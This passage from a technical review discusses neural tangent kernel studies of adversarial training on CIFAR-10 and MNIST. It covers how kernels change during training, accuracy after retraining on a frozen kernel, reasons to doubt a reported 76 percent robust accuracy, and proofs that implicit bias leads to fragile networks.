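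All three measures mostly reflect large eigenvalues. Suppose two kernels share a top eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and each also has ten eigenvalues of 0.1 whose eigenvectors are orthogonal to the other kernel's ten. Their distance is only 0.09, even though they have just one eigenvector in common. An interpolating predictor divides by the eigenvalues, so the directions with small eigenvalues can contribute much of its slope. Two kernels can therefore be close by this measure and still produce predictors that respond differently to attack.

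### Kernels after standard and adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, once on clean images and once on adversarial examples generated by PGD with 20 steps of 2/255 and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. They kept the learning rate at 0.01, used no data augmentation, and computed the kernel on the same batch of images throughout.

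Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training it rotated further from its starting point, but after a few epochs it stopped rotating and growing. The standard kernel kept growing until its norm was orders of magnitude larger. The top 20 eigenvalues made up a larger share of the spectrum under adversarial training, and the corresponding part of the kernel rotated about as much as the whole, while under standard training it rotated less. A smaller network on MNIST gave similar results, except that the share of the top eigenvalues fell below the standard level when the adversarial examples came from FGSM. Tsilivis and Kempe connect this exception to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness.

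They do not find the smaller norm surprising, since kernel entries measure similarity between images and a robust model should give high similarity to fewer pairs. Some of the difference may only reflect the scale of the outputs. In a ReLU network without biases and with seven layers of weights, scaling all the weights by the same factor so that the outputs become ten times as large makes the kernel about 50 times as large without changing any predicted class. A network trained on clean images usually fits them more closely than an adversarially trained one fits its perturbed images, so it probably ends with larger outputs.

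Tsilivis and Kempe infer from the top features' larger share that the adversarially trained network depends more on its most robust features. That is plausible, but their evidence that top features are robust comes from infinite-width kernels. They did not attack the features of the learned kernels one by one.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, made similar measurements on ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255, computing the kernel on 500 training images. Ordinary and adversarial training each brought the kernel close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels were different. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, though much less than it had at the start. The kernel from ordinary training therefore seems closer to the adversarial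 kernel than to the initial one.

One of their results appears to conflict with the previous experiment. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial training gives the kernel a higher effective rank, which means that its weight is spread over more eigenvectors. Effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of eigenvalue $i$ in the sum of all eigenvalues. It ranges from 1, when a single eigenvalue dominates, to the number of images, when all are equal. But effective rank and the share at the top can rise together, because the latter uses squared eigenvalues and so barely registers a long tail of small ones:

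| Eigenvalues of a kernel on 500 images | Share of the top 20 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of size 1, 480 of size 0.05 | 94% | 225 |
| 20 of size 1, 30 of size 0.5, the rest zero | 73% | 47 |

### A second period of change

The kernel's early settling depends on the training schedule. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150, a common schedule for adversarial training. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs, hardly moved until epoch 100, and then changed sharply again. Tsilivis and Kempe could not have seen this second change because they never lowered the learning rate, and Loo and colleagues stopped after 100 epochs.

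The longer runs also undermine effective rank as a sign of robustness. Adversarially trained networks had a higher effective rank than ordinarily trained ones for the first 100 epochs, as Loo and colleagues had found. After the learning rate fell, effective rank was about the same for ordinary, FGSM and PGD training, although only PGD training had produced a robust network. It was lower for a fourth method, TE, which avoids robust overfitting.

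A measure called kernel specialization did better. It is the ratio of how well one class's kernel matches that class's labels to how well the kernels of all classes match them on average, so a value of 1 means no specialization. Loo and colleagues found less specialization after adversarial training, which suggests that several classes share features. Li and colleagues found that values close to 1 were associated with higher robustness when they computed the kernel on adversarial examples, but not when they used clean images.

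The two studies disagree about early training. Li and colleagues report that ordinary training and the adversarial methods all reach the same kernel early on and separate only after the learning rate falls, whereas Loo and colleagues found distinct kernels within their 100 epochs. If the early kernel is the same either way, training can start on clean images, which take less computation than adversarial ones. Li and colleagues tested this. Using clean images for the first 100 of 200 epochs cut training time on one graphics card from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds, with about the same final clean and robust accuracy. Switching to adversarial images at epoch 140 instead cut it to 8,900 seconds.

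These savings are useful whether or not the kernels are identical. A network trained only on clean images has almost no robust accuracy. If its kernel is nearly indistinguishable from that of an adversarially trained network at the same epoch, either the kernel distance does not capture the part of the kernel that matters for robustness, or the difference in robustness comes from how each network fit the data with its kernel.

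### Retraining on a frozen kernel

Loo and colleagues separated the kernel from the fit by training in two stages. They first trained ResNet-18 normally for $t$ epochs, on clean or adversarial images, to reach weights $\theta_t$. They then trained this linear model for another 100 epochs:

$$f(x)=(\theta-\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x).$$

In the second stage, Loo and colleagues trained the network's linearization at epoch $t$ without its current output $f_t(x)$, a method they call centred training. This model outputs zero everywhere at the start of this stage, so the first stage can influence the result only through the kernel. They also froze the running averages that batch normalization uses to rescale each layer, because changing them would change the kernel.

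The table gives mean accuracy in percent over three runs on CIFAR-10. Attacked accuracy is robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Frozen kernel | Clean retraining: clean accuracy | Clean retraining: attacked accuracy | Adversarial retraining: clean accuracy | Adversarial retraining: attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At initialization | 34.11 | 0.00 | 10.46 | 6.27 |
| After 100 epochs of ordinary training | 85.06 | 41.41 | 84.85 | 76.15 |
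| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65 | 55.46 | 81.23 | 57.50 |

Adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.58 percent clean accuracy and 51.77 percent robust accuracy. By this measure, ordinary training on the frozen adversarial kernel raises robustness by almost 4 points. A kernel frozen after only ten epochs of adversarial training gave 62.09 percent.

Loo and colleagues got the 76.1 percent in the paper's abstract from a different combination, training adversarially on top of the kernel that ordinary training had produced. They say they have no clear explanation for the result. One of their guesses is that ordinary training first finds features that predict the class, so adversarial training then only has to set linear weights, which is a more stable problem.

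The kernel from ordinary training also gave 41.41 percent robust accuracy after retraining on clean images alone, although the original network had practically none. Loo and colleagues attribute this difference to when the kernels become robust. Every kernel during training contributes to the network's final output, but the network has mostly fitted its data by about epoch 30, so the later, more robust kernels add little. Centred training discards the early contributions and fits the data again with the final kernel.

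Tsilivis and Kempe had less success with linearization. They linearized their convolutional network after 0, 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training at 8/255, then continued adversarial training on the linear model. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with the full network, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they linearized. The kernel was therefore still changing in useful ways after it had apparently settled. Similarly, Loo and colleagues gained only about 2 points from further adversarial training on an adversarial kernel.

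### How reliable the 76 percent is

A budget of 4/255 is half the usual one, so 76.15 percent is not comparable with most published figures. The attack's small effect is also suspicious, since PGD lowered this model's accuracy by less than 9 points but the adversarially trained network's by 30. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and that nobody has shown that it works against centred or linearized ones.

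PGD may be unreliable for centred ReLU networks because the slope it follows omits jumps in their output. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, but its gradient with respect to the weights jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. A centred model's output is a weighted sum of those gradients, so it jumps too. In a very wide network, the jumps are so small and numerous that they blend into a smooth additional slope. For the two training points at right angles in the earlier worked case, this additional slope accounts for about 30 percent of the kernel predictor's gradient, and an attacker who differentiates a finite centred network would miss it. Engel and colleagues avoided the problem by using sigmoid units.

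Another experiment by Loo and colleagues fits this explanation. They took the network with ten epochs of adversarial training and trained it on clean images in two ways, subtracting the starting output both times. Robust accuracy was 62.09 percent with the kernel frozen and 44.99 percent with ordinary gradient descent at a very low learning rate, although clean accuracy was almost the same and gradient descent moved the kernel by a distance of only 0.014. Loo and colleagues conclude that full robustness requires a frozen kernel. But the unfrozen model is continuous, so PGD may have attacked it more effectively.

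The robust accuracy of 76.15 percent is therefore an upper bound, and the true value could be far lower. AutoAttack would be a better test because it includes an attack that uses no gradients. Adversarial examples made for the parent network would also be a better test. If they lowered the centred model's accuracy further than its own PGD examples did, PGD must have missed stronger examples. Loo and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from centred models to fully trained networks, and found the examples far less effective than ones made for ordinary networks. The two models may use different features, as Loo and colleagues suggest, or PGD may find poor adversarial examples for centred models.

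The results also depend on how batch normalization is implemented. When Loo and colleagues let the batch normalization averages change during centred training, clean accuracy fell from 81.73 to 30.80 percent and robust accuracy from 62.09 to 19.45. Li and colleagues found a related effect in ordinary adversarial training. Replacing the running averages with those of the current batch hardly affected clean accuracy but substantially changed robust accuracy on test images.

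### Feature learning as a cause of vulnerability

Leaving the kernel regime does not by itself make a network robust. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that feature learning can lead to a fragile network even when a much more robust one exists. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

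Their inputs come from $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to each other. All inputs in a cluster share a label. A two-layer ReLU network of any width trains both of its layers on the logistic loss, in steps so small that time is continuous. Earlier theorems showed that once the training loss falls below $1/n$, the weights grow without bound and their direction converges to a stationary point of

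$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Since the weights grow without bound, even a very wide network eventually leaves the kernel regime under this loss.

Frei and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, every such stationary point classifies new inputs accurately but is fragile. If each label covers a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can change the predicted class of almost any input. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works for all inputs and for every network that training could reach. A robust network would withstand perturbations of up to $\sqrt d/8$.

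One example has 100 perpendicular cluster centres in 10,000 dimensions, half with each label. The clusters are tight enough to treat as points, and each input has length 100.

- The robust network has one neuron for each cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for all other clusters. Near any input, the output depends on one direction only, and an attacker has to move the input by 50 to bring the output to zero.
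- An averaging network needs only two neurons. One points along the average of the 50 positive centres and the other along the average of the 50 negative ones. It also classifies every input correctly, but its output responds to all 100 directions at once, so a perturbation of length 10 is enough.

The minimization favours averaging because one neuron can cover 50 clusters. If both networks output ±1 at the cluster centres, and the weights in each are scaled between layers to minimize the norm, the robust network's squared weight norm is about 700 times that of the averaging network.

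Lazy training on these points, calculated as regression with the two-layer ReLU kernel, would put the decision boundary at a distance of about 19 from each input. The kernel predictor is much less robust than the robust network but about twice as robust as the averaging network, so feature learning makes vulnerability worse here.

The proof requires the number of clusters to be small relative to the dimension. For inputs with the dimension of CIFAR-10 images and clusters about one unit in radius around perpendicular centres, it allows at most nine. The rates $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $\sqrt d$ then differ by at most a factor of three, which the unknown constants could easily cancel. If the cluster radius equals the length of the centre vectors, even two clusters require more than a million dimensions. Frei and colleagues characterize only the limit of training, so the theorem does not show how soon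 a network becomes fragile.

An earlier paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), proved fragility only at the training points, for datasets whose points are nearly perpendicular and therefore fewer than the input dimensions. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent on clustered data makes each neuron's weights an average of cluster centres, and reports the same tendency in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also finds that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. This makes sense if the extra labels distinguish clusters within a class, because a neuron that responds equally to all those clusters cannot tell them apart.

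Changing the activation can reverse the outcome. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, prove that on similar data, gradient flow leads to a robust network if the activation is a polynomial version of ReLU. A rough calculation suggests why. A unit vector along the average of $q$ perpendicular centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt q$ with each of them. If the activation raises its input to the power $p$, a shared neuron in that direction needs a strength of $q^{p/2}$ to give the same output at each centre as a separate neuron of strength 1. The separate neurons have a total strength of $q$, so sharing needs more strength once $p$ exceeds 2. For 50 clusters, separate neurons need a total strength of 50, while a shared neuron needs about 7 with ordinary ReLU and 354 with a cubed activation.

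Whether feature learning helps therefore depends on which features are easiest for the network to represent. This also fits the measurements on frozen kernels. Ordinary training may find a kernel that can be used to build a robust classifier, even though the classifier it produces is fragile.

### Fixed and learned kernels at the same budget

We can roughly compare fixed NTKs with networks that learn features at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255. The fixed-kernel figures come from Fu and Wang, and the last two rows come from Singh and colleagues.

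| Model | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width NTK interpolants | 1.3 to 10.0 | PGD, 10 steps |
| Infinite-width NTK with learned stopping times (Adv-NTK), best architecture | 26.8 | PGD, 10 steps |
| Frozen kernel from ordinary training, clean retraining (Loo and colleagues) | 32.3 | PGD |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (Loo and colleagues) | 35.8 | PGD |
| Frozen kernel from adversarial training, clean retraining (Loo and colleagues) | 49.2 | PGD |
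| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 42.2 | PGD, 40 steps |
| Large network with extra data, adversarial training | 59.5 | AutoAttack |

The large network is more than 30 points ahead of the best fixed NTK, even though it faced a stronger attack. Newer networks may do even better. Some of the gap is due to the amount of data, since Adv-NTK used only 12,000 images. The doubts about PGD that apply to the 76 percent figure also apply to the figures for frozen learned kernels.

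The two ResNet-18 rows show how much training details matter. Loo and colleagues took their measurement at the end of training and saw robust overfitting at this budget, so stopping earlier would have given a higher figure.

### Which kernel conclusions carry over

Attacks computed from the kernel at initialization do not transfer to ordinary networks. Loo and colleagues trained centred models on the initial kernel of ResNet-18, made adversarial examples for them, and tested the examples on fully trained networks. They did not transfer at all, whether those networks had been trained on clean or adversarial images. By contrast, Tsilivis and Kempe had found nearly perfect transfer to wide networks with one hidden layer in the lazy regime.

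The attacks may have failed to transfer because the trained network's kernel is very different from the initial one, or because the source model was poor, with a clean accuracy of only 34 percent. An infinite-width convolutional kernel would classify CIFAR-10 better and might therefore give better attacks, but none of these studies tested attacks from one on a network trained for accuracy.

The evidence on the other main conclusions is mixed:

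| Conclusion in the kernel regime | Evidence from networks that learn features |
|---|---|
| Long adversarial training lowers robust test accuracy | Confirmed as a pattern in ResNet-18, but the cause may differ |
| Fitting noisy labels hurts adversarial error more than clean error | Confirmed in one small network, which predicted fuel consumption |
| The kernel keeps its initial value | Contradicted early in training and again after the learning rate falls |
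| Adversarial training ends at the same predictor as ordinary training | Contradicted, since the two give different kernels and very different robust accuracy |
| Vulnerability comes from the random initial output | Incomplete, since Frei and colleagues prove fragility in a limit where the initial output no longer matters |
| Features with large eigenvalues are more robust | Untested for individual features of learned kernels |
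| Even activations reduce sensitivity | Untested in networks trained for accuracy |
| Benign overfitting of noisy labels leaves a network fragile | Untested outside the high-dimensional NTK setting of Hao and Zhang |

The row on large eigenvalues matters most for explaining adversarial training, but the existing measurements appear to conflict. In the kernel regime, networks fit robust features early and fragile ones later. In ResNet-18, models built on kernels from early in training had little robust accuracy, and the kernel became more robust as training continued. Both can be true because the kernel-regime result describes the order in which a fixed kernel fits its components, while in ResNet-18 the components themselves change.

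Loo and colleagues searched for images that best match the kernel's top four eigenvectors. The results looked like noise for the initial kernel, showed some edges after ordinary training, and clearly resembled particular classes after adversarial training. But optimizing the input to any robust network tends to produce recognizable images, so these images are weak evidence about the individual eigenvectors. A direct test would be to split a centred model into its kernel features, attack each one separately, and compare its robustness with its eigenvalue at several epochs of ordinary and adversarial training.
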